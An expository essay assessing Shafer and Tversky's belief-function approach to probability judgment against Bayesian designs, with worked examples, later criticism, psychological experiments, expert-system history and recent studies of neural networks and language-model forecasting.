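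Curt is sure to win if he slows by less than 3%, or not at all, and Cowan can't speed up. The degree of belief that Curt wins is therefore (0.85 + 0.03) × (0.70 + 0.20), or 0.792. Cowan is sure to win if Curt slows by 3% or more without collapsing and Cowan can at least maintain his pace, so the degree of belief that Cowan wins is 0.07 × 0.80, or 0.056. The remaining 0.152 is uncommitted.

The Bayesian answer was 0.88 because the assessor also judged Curt's chances in the cases where the two descriptions don't settle the race. Those judgments split the 0.152 into 0.084 for Curt and 0.068 for Cowan. The belief-function design doesn't require these judgments, which is a real advantage here because they include the cells of the Bayesian table that looked most like speculation. It also lets the assessor say less about Curt. If her evidence supports to degree 0.85 that he will maintain his pace,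 but gives her no positive reason to think he will slow down or collapse, the degrees of belief become 0.765 for Curt and 0 for Cowan.

Shafer and Tversky represent each of the three arguments about the fossils with a belief function. Under the "main two-species hypothesis" below, forms I and II are the male and female of one species, and form III is a separate species.

| Argument | What it supports | m-value |
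|---|---|---|
| Two such species could not coexist | One species | 0.75 |
| | Uncommitted | 0.25 |
| The skulls are too diverse | Three species | 0.50 |
| | Three species, or the main two-species hypothesis | 0.45 |
| | Either of these, or II and III as male and female | 0.04 |
| | Uncommitted | 0.01 |
| Forms I and II are absent from the Far East | Three species, or the main two-species hypothesis | 0.99 |
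| | Uncommitted | 0.01 |

The reprint mistakenly omits three species from the proposition with the m-value of 0.04. The 1983 report includes them, and only that version reproduces the published results.

The argument for one species contradicts nearly everything else, so Dempster's rule discards about three quarters of the total. This gives degrees of belief of 0.50 in three species and 0.9992 in "three species, or the main two-species hypothesis". The Bayesian analysis gives 0.80 and 0.9992.

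The two analyses treat the skulls' diversity and the absence from the Far East in the same way. Under each argument, the plausibility of each hypothesis equals its likelihood ratio in the Bayesian analysis. Replacing the first belief function with the Bayesian priors and applying Dempster's rule gives exactly the Bayesian probability of three species. The whole gap between 0.50 and 0.80 therefore comes from the 0.25 that the Bayesian had to divide among four hypotheses.

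### Is it the stronger argument?

In the article, though not in the 1983 report, Shafer and Tversky add that the belief-function analysis "can be regarded as a stronger argument" because it makes slightly more modest assumptions. This claim is only partly convincing. Where the two analyses agree, the extra Bayesian assumption hardly matters, since the Bayesian probability of "three species, or the main two-species hypothesis" would be 0.9988 or 0.9993 with the two other ways of dividing the 0.25 that Shafer and Tversky mention. The analyses disagree about Walker and Leakey's actual conclusion, that there were three species, which the belief-function analysis supports much less strongly.

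Not every Bayesian would accept 0.50 as a minimum, either. Someone who starts out thinking the main two-species hypothesis ten times as probable as three species would end up giving three species a probability of about 0.17, because the diversity of the skulls favours three species by only two to one. This starting point isn't absurd, since Walker and Leakey had thought it likely that forms I and II were one species until form III was found at the site.

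Leaving the 0.25 undivided therefore involves judging that there is no evidence about how to divide it. That judgment seems right for the evidence Shafer and Tversky list, which their second analysis describes better than their first. But the second analysis supports a weaker conclusion about three species, so "stronger" is an overstatement.

### Conflicting experts

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a well-known example of how Dempster's rule can go wrong when it discards a lot of conflicting probability. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 0.99 chance of concussion and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards the 99.99% of the probability that falls on conflicting pairs of diagnoses. It then returns a degree of belief of 1 in a tumour,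 which both doctors thought very unlikely.

A Bayesian who treated the two opinions as independent likelihoods would reach the same certainty. The problem comes from taking each doctor's zero literally. In the language of belief functions, the analyst can address this by discounting, which means scaling down an expert's m-values and leaving the difference uncommitted. If the analyst trusts each doctor only 90%, the degree of belief in a tumour falls from 1 to about 0.01, and meningitis and concussion each get about 0.47.

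So Zadeh's example doesn't refute the rule, but it shows why an analyst should report how much the rule discarded, since that amount can't be recovered from the rescaled numbers.

### Lower bounds, alibis and proof

Peter Williams, in his review of Shafer's book, wanted to treat degrees of belief as cautious betting rates. This is close to treating them as lower bounds on probabilities, so that a degree of belief of 0.5 means "the probability is at least 0.5". That reading is mathematically natural because every belief function has the form of a set of lower bounds. In *Constructive Probability*, Shafer replied that this is a different theory with a different scale. That theory's canonical examples are games in which chance generates the truth but the player only partly knows the chances.

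The two theories can produce very different results from the same numbers when new evidence arrives. In Shafer's example, a detective has evidence of strength 0.95 that a burglar lives in a certain rooming house with five lodgers. Two of them then produce airtight alibis. With belief functions, the full 0.95 passes to the other three. If the detective knows only that the chance the burglar lives in the house is at least 0.95, the lower bound for those three is zero, because all of the 0.95 might have belonged to the two with alibis. To avoid this, the detective has to add an assumption, such as equal chances for the lodgers, which gives a lower bound of 0.92.

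With twenty lodgers and nineteen alibis, the same assumption gives only 0.49 for the last lodger, while belief functions still give 0.95. Shafer counts this sensitivity to the number of lodgers against the lower-bound theory, but it can also seem right, because each alibi makes it a little more likely that the trail to the house was false. With belief functions, suspicion of the house stays at 0.95 through nineteen alibis and falls to zero with the twentieth. Shafer could reply that a detective who thinks the alibis cast doubt on the trail should include that doubt as further evidence.

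Williams also objected to how the theory handles conditional bets. Before the alibis are known, it doesn't justify paying anything for a bet on the other three lodgers that is called off if one of the first two is guilty. Afterward, it justifies paying up to 95 cents for a bet on those three that pays a dollar. Shafer answered that the original evidence gave no particular support to those three until the alibis arrived. He held that the price of a conditional bet has to stay the same only if one thinks of the truth as generated by chance.

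In 1990, Judea Pearl made the related argument that Bel(A) measures the probability that the evidence proves A, not the probability that A is true. This more or less follows from the definition of Bel, which adds up the chances that the message implies A, so the dispute is over whether this number is useful.

Suppose a stranger has written "heads" or "tails" on a folded piece of paper, and someone is about to toss a fair coin. A Bayesian gives a probability of one half that the coin will match the paper, whatever they think the stranger wrote. With belief functions, if there is no evidence about what the stranger wrote, the degree of belief in a match is 0, because neither result of the toss implies a match. When the person unfolds the paper, their degree of belief rises to one half, whichever word is on it. The initial 0 correctly reports what the evidence proves, but it is hard to defend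 as a guide to what to expect, because the person knows before unfolding the paper that their degree of belief will become one half.

### Who decides what is independent?

Dempster's rule requires independent items of evidence, and critics complained that Shafer offered only intuition for deciding which items are independent. Shafer quotes Teddy Seidenfeld as writing that the Bayesian theory at least "provides the machinery for deciding whether the data are mutually independent." Shafer replied that this machinery works only after someone has judged that it applies. A Bayesian who conditions on new evidence also has to judge that the way they learned it doesn't matter.

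Shafer (1981), in *Two Theories of Probability*, illustrates this with his own house in Kansas. He wanted to know whether the section with a concrete floor was older than the one with an oak floor. He gave a degree of belief of 0.8 that the partition between them had once been an outside wall, and 0.98 that it rested on the concrete floor. Neither proposition settles the question alone, but together they imply, with a degree of belief of 0.784, that the concrete section came first. Three more items, including an elderly neighbour's hesitant memory, raise this to 0.98, and a Bayesian analysis in the 2016 talk gives the same figure. Shafer admits that somebody else might suspect that two of his items, the footing under the oak floor and some stubs of timber in the attic, both rest on the same misunderstanding about houses. Calculation couldn't settle this, so he had to use his own judgment,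 and he decided that they didn't.

Even with this reply, the two languages are not equally able to handle dependent evidence. A Bayesian can judge how probable the second of two dependent items is given the first. Dempster's rule can't use such a judgment, so the analyst has to sort the evidence again until the uncertainties are separate.

In Shafer's example, Betty and Sally both report hearing a burglar in his house, but both might have heard a dog. Each has a 0.9 probability of being reliable about having heard one or the other, and other evidence gives a degree of belief of 0.7 that there was no dog. Each report alone therefore supports a burglar to degree 0.63, and combining the two as if they were independent gives 0.86. But both depend on the same evidence about the dog, which the analyst should count only once. The probability that at least one of the women is reliable is 0.99, and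 multiplying this by 0.7 gives a degree of belief of 0.69 that there was a burglar.

This works well once someone has thought of the dog. Shafer concedes that dividing evidence into dependent arguments is often easy and that finding independent ones is harder, but he thinks a theory that makes people look for independent ones addresses the real problem.

### Betting games for both languages

In 1981, Shafer called it misleading to speak of a "betting interpretation" of probability, but he later made betting much more central. In *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment* (2008), he interprets a probability as a price that nobody can beat. If tickets on an event are for sale at this price, no strategy for buying and selling them will multiply the money risked by a large factor. By 2016, he was using such betting games as the canonical examples for both languages.

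On this account, Betty's 0.9 is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if she is reliable. The analyst judges that hearing what she said about the car wouldn't help anyone beat that price, and so can keep the 0.9 and transfer it to the proposition that a limb fell. Bayesian conditioning requires a similar judgment, that apart from the new fact, one has learned nothing that would help beat the probabilities. Shafer can now make his reply to Seidenfeld more precise by saying what someone is judging when they call evidence independent.

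The change from 1985 is smaller than it looks. The article's canonical examples were already games of chance in which the chances were also fair betting rates. Shafer now treats the betting as basic, but he doesn't ask people to weigh evidence by imagining what they would bet, the practice he and Tversky had criticised. In the 2016 talk, he still describes probability judgment as an argument by analogy and refers to their article for its designs. The problem of repetition also remains, because a price for a single event is unbeatable only as part of a sequence of similar forecasts.

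The judgment that a price is still unbeatable can also be difficult. In an example Shafer gave in 2008, a witness called Tom is precise with probability 0.7, approximately right with probability 0.2 and unreliable with probability 0.1. He says that Glenn paid $10, but Glenn can only have paid nothing, $1 or $5. Tom can't have been precise, and if he was approximately right, Glenn paid $5. Rescaling the other two probabilities gives a degree of belief of 2/3 that Glenn paid $5. This assumes that Tom's impossible answer gives no further evidence about whether he is approximately right or unreliable, but many people would take it as a sign that he is unreliable.

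## What experiments with people and work on AI systems show

Shafer and Tversky support their argument with worked examples, not experiments, but parts of it depend on facts about people. The language of belief functions is useful only if people can learn it and use it to express something they can't express with probabilities. A better design should lead to better judgments. Psychologists have studied how people learn and use belief functions, and some of the most relevant recent evidence about designs comes from AI forecasting.

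### Teaching people to use belief functions

Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, asked 66 graduate students, none of them in law, to assess evidence in an invented murder case. ("Dempster-Shafer theory" is another name for the theory of belief functions.) Someone had shot an executive in his office, and exactly one of seven suspects was guilty. Each item of evidence came with a list of the suspects it applied to. One item, for example, was that the victim had recently fired suspects A, B and E.

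The students divided a total of 1 among sets of suspects, which amounts to stating m-values. A student who found the firings only mildly suspicious could put 0.4 on "A, B or E" and leave the other 0.6 uncommitted by putting it on the set of all seven. On average, the students committed 0.41 to the suspects a firing pointed to, 0.83 to those with a matching blood type, and 0.21 to baseball fans when a valuable baseball was missing.

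An experimenter taught each student the notation, using seven examples and a practice case about a stolen car. The students then judged 18 single items, four pairs and 17 sets of three. Nobody taught them how to combine items.

In 95% of the 1,188 responses to single items of evidence, the students committed belief only to the set the evidence pointed to, or left it uncommitted. The figure was 59% in an earlier experiment, reported in Curley and Golden's *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief* (1994), and Curley credits the improvement to better training. Average uncommitted belief fell from 0.53 with one item to 0.32 with two and 0.20 with three. When successive items all pointed to the same suspect, 22 of 33 students left less belief uncommitted at each step, and only one consistently averaged the items.

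The students' reactions to conflicting evidence varied more. Suppose one item supports D's guilt to degree 0.7 and another supports G's to degree 0.4. Only one person is guilty, so 0.28 of the total falls on a contradiction. Dempster's rule discards the 0.28 and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.25 uncommitted. Ronald Yager's rule instead adds the 0.28 to the uncommitted belief, which rises from 0.18 to 0.46. A person can therefore end up less committed than after the stronger item alone, which left 0.30 uncommitted.

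Curley applied both rules to the numbers each student had given for single items. For conflicting evidence, Dempster's rule predicted an average uncommitted belief of 0.25 and Yager's predicted 0.44. The students' actual average was 0.27.

That average makes Dempster's rule look like a better description of individuals than it is. Two thirds of the 524 responses fell outside the two predictions, with 219 below Dempster's and 127 above Yager's. Only 25 students had a consistent pattern. Of these, 17 kept committing belief to particular suspects despite the conflict, much as Dempster's rule does. The other eight left even more belief uncommitted than Yager's rule would.

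The students also put more belief on single suspects than Dempster's rule predicts. With three items of evidence, the average was 0.58 rather than the predicted 0.41, and the gap came mainly from cases where the evidence didn't conflict. Some students made distinctions the evidence didn't support, such as putting belief on A alone when one item pointed to "A or D" and another to D. Curley suggests that they may have been preparing to act, since eventually one person has to be accused.

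Curley cites Shafer and Tversky's article as a main reason to take belief functions seriously, but his experiment supports only part of their case. No response was correct or incorrect, so the experiment can't show whether belief functions improve anyone's judgment. The 95% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the training told students to use the full set of suspects for inconclusive evidence, and one of its examples had the same form that Curley later counted as valid. The result mainly shows that people can learn the notation in under two hours. The responses to several items of evidence are more informative, because the students had to work out for themselves how to combine the items.

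Curley concludes that the students distinguished the weight of evidence from the probability of guilt. This is plausible, but asking them for probabilities as well would have tested it more directly. An experiment he cites by Briggs and Krantz (1992) gives his conclusion a little support. They found that people could judge the strength of one designated item of evidence separately from the relevant evidence around it, as a belief-function design requires.

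### Why support theory is a different theory

In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a descriptive theory of how people judge probabilities, called support theory. It says that a person judges the probability of A, as opposed to B, by comparing the support s that each hypothesis seems to have:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

The support for a hypothesis depends on how it is described. Suppose "death from natural causes" has a support of 6 and "death from unnatural causes" has a support of 4, so the judged probability of natural causes is 6/10, or 0.6. If the question instead lists heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the list may bring more possibilities to mind. If the supports of its items add up to 9, the judged probability rises to 9/13, or 0.69, although the event is the same. Tversky and Koehler called this effect unpacking.

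A belief function must give two descriptions of the same proposition the same degree of belief, whereas in support theory the judged probability can depend on the description. In support theory, the judged probabilities of a proposition and its negation always add to 1, but degrees of belief need not. The theories also depart from additivity in opposite directions. The degree of belief in "heart disease or cancer" is at least the sum of the degrees of belief in each, while in support theory the separate probabilities of heart disease and cancer tend to add to more than the probability of "heart disease or cancer".

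Curley points out that the word "support" can cause confusion, because Shafer had used it in 1976 for the weight of evidence. Tversky and Koehler measured what they called support by asking people to rate how strong basketball teams were, or how suspicious suspects seemed, and used the ratings to explain probability judgments. In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky distinguished probability judgments from judgments of how far a specific body of evidence confirms a hypothesis, and expected the two to follow different rules. So support theory doesn't show that people can't use belief functions.

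Breaking a hypothesis into parts may raise its judged probability without adding any evidence, which is a problem for Bayesian designs. If a design lists five ways for a project to fail but treats success as a single possibility, the list may make failure seem more likely. Someone comparing two designs would need to check whether the more detailed one brought out real knowledge or only split one side into more parts.

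### Belief functions in expert systems

AI researchers took up Shafer's 1976 book four years before the article appeared. Shafer recalls that three papers at an August 1981 conference in Vancouver recommended his theory for reasoning under uncertainty. Their authors had all heard about it from John Lowrance, a doctoral student who had toured California laboratories looking for a job.

Many of these researchers were building expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, often written as if-then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, a medical system developed at Stanford. Its builders attached "certainty factors" to its rules and combined them in an ad hoc way. Gordon and Shortliffe explained the appeal of belief functions in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1984). A laboratory test may show that an infection comes from one of a group of bacteria without favouring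 any member of the group, and a belief function can assign belief to the whole group without dividing it among the members.

In Gordon and Shortliffe's simplified example, a patient's jaundice has four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. One finding supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6, and another counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7. Dempster's rule combines these into a degree of belief of 0.42 in cirrhosis, although neither finding alone supports cirrhosis specifically. They thought the theory suited MYCIN well but had not yet implemented it there.

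Shafer brought the article's ideas into this field with *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), which he had presented in 1985. The paper cites the article and uses its vocabulary of canonical examples and designs. Shafer thought expert-system builders liked belief functions largely because they were modular. A builder can add an if-then rule to a program without rewriting the others. A Bayesian design fixes in advance which probabilities it needs, but Dempster's rule lets the builder add or remove an item of evidence, provided it is independent of the rest.

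Shafer warned that this modularity was only a matter of degree. In his example, Fred, who speaks truthfully 80% of the time, says that the streets are slippery. A thermometer with a 99% chance of working shows that it is too warm for ice to form on streets with traffic. If Fred's reliability and the thermometer's are independent, the degree of belief that the streets are slippery is 0.04. It falls to 0.005 if Fred would probably notice a broken thermometer and tends to talk carelessly when something is wrong. A builder therefore can't add the thermometer to the system without considering how its reliability is related to Fred's.

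In *Hierarchical Evidence and Belief Functions* (2013), a paper from 1988, Black and Laskey demonstrate a further difficulty with if-then rules. In their example, a conference's acceptance of their paper supports "the company will pay for the trip" to degree 0.8, and a rejection supports it to degree 0.5. The evidence so far gives a degree of belief of 0.3 in acceptance and 0.2 in rejection, with 0.5 uncommitted.

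The committed belief contributes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.34, to the belief that the company will pay. The uncommitted half contributes only if both rules hold, because the company will then pay whatever happens to the paper. The chance that both hold is 0.4 if the rules are independent, 0.5 if they hold together as often as possible, and 0.3 if they hold together as rarely as possible. Adding half of this chance to 0.34 gives a final degree of belief of 0.54, 0.59 or 0.49.

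In a Bayesian system, the probability of acceptance and the two conditional probabilities would determine the answer. In a belief-function system, somebody also has to judge how the rules are related, and Black and Laskey weren't sure they understood what that judgment meant. They concluded that people need canonical examples for the links between hypotheses as well as for single hypotheses. The lack of such examples is a gap in the semantics, and it affects the systems for which belief functions had seemed most convenient.

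Shafer expected Bayesian designs to suit systems used repeatedly under constant conditions, and belief functions to suit systems where each use involved an unusual mixture of evidence. But he thought all such systems would fall far short of human flexibility, because people can design a probability argument as well as carry one out. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1987), he wrote that the real challenge for AI was "to build systems that can design probability arguments." Lindley replied in the same journal issue that probability could do anything the alternatives could do, and do it better.

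### What do a neural network's numbers measure?

Some recent neural networks produce belief functions directly. An ordinary image classifier gives a probability to each class, such as "cat" or "dog". A random-set network, the main contribution of the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), can also give m-values to sets of classes. For example, it might give 0.8 to "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. Both works draw on Shafer's 1976 book but are only indirectly relevant to the article.

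A random-set network learns its m-values from training data, so nobody compares an item of evidence with a canonical example. The m-values may still be useful, but their meaning has to come from something other than that comparison.

In *Random-Set Large Language Models*, that source is a credal set, a set of probability distributions. If 0.8 goes to "cat or dog" and the rest is uncommitted, the set contains every distribution that gives "cat or dog" a probability of at least 0.8. A larger set indicates more epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of knowledge. This is close to the lower-bound reading that Shafer had rejected.

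This reading can be partly tested. We can observe an image's label but not its true probabilities, so Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) test a weaker condition in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*. They check whether some weighted average of the predictions in the set, with weights that may vary from image to image, matches the observed frequencies.

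Suppose two classifiers always give "cat" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for a certain type of image. If 90% of these images show cats, the set of two predictions fails the test, because no weighted average of them can reach 0.9. If 70% do, the set passes, because an average of 0.7 fits. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a set containing every possible distribution would always pass but give no information about the image.

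Evidential deep learning is a related method with more serious problems. In its usual form for classification, a network outputs an amount of "evidence" for each class. The m-value for a class is its evidence divided by the total evidence plus the number of classes, and the belief left over from all the m-values is uncommitted. With three classes and seven units of evidence, all for "cat", the m-value for "cat" is 7/(7 + 3), or 0.7, and the uncommitted belief is 0.3.

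But "evidence" here is a quantity that the network computes, not material that a person could examine and dispute, and it may not track how much the network has learned. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to users' clicks, accepts earlier proofs that the training objective favours putting all the probability on a single point, so perfect training would remove the spread that is supposed to express uncertainty. In practice, stopping training early and rewarding spread-out distributions can prevent this, and the paper defends the result only as a useful heuristic. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) finds that the networks also can't learn from training examples for which they output no evidence, which are the ones they most need to learn from.

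### Does splitting a question improve forecasts?

Forecasting tests designs more directly, because researchers can score many forecasts against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested four language models from 2024 on 100 questions about events in December of that year. They compared 37 sets of instructions with a plain request for a probability. The table shows how some of these sets changed the Brier score.

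| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reason in a Bayesian way | +0.030 |
| Make a Fermi estimate | +0.008 |
| Decompose the event | +0.007 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Think in frequencies | −0.014 |

A Fermi estimate builds an answer from several rough guesses, as in the egg example. Of these five effects, only the harm from the Bayesian instruction was statistically significant in the main analysis. In a simpler analysis, the improvements from base rates and frequencies were also significant. These results fit Shafer and Tversky's preference for the frequency semantics, but the effects are small, and Shafer and Tversky were writing about people.

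The Bayesian instruction may have done poorly because it made the models more confident without giving them better grounds, which would make the result weaker evidence against Bayesian designs in general. Forecasts made with the instruction were an average of 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request.

In a second study, which added two early reasoning models, an instruction written by expert human forecasters worsened the score by 0.023. It told the model to think of two or three related statements and say how the odds would change if each were true. By Shafer and Tversky's standards, this design was incomplete because it left out how probable the statements were and what the odds would be if they were false, both of which are needed to combine the answers by the rule of total probability.

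Shafer and Tversky consider a design good when it suits a particular problem and person, but Schoenegger and colleagues applied each instruction to all 100 questions, whether they concerned share prices, wars or the weather. This is another, more general reason not to judge the article by these results.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, came closer to fitting the design to the problem. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions intended to help forecast the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the main question. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and using subquestions gave a better score in 94.4% of random resamples of the data.

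This result is encouraging, but it's unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting the question. The subquestions also brought in extra research, mostly gathered two days after the original research, and there was no comparison that added the same research without splitting the question. The improvement was entirely in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

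Bosse and colleagues don't cite the article, and Gemini had no fixed rule for combining the answers to the subquestions. But the agent chose the subquestions itself, which is at least a simple version of the ability to design that Shafer found missing from the expert systems of 1985.
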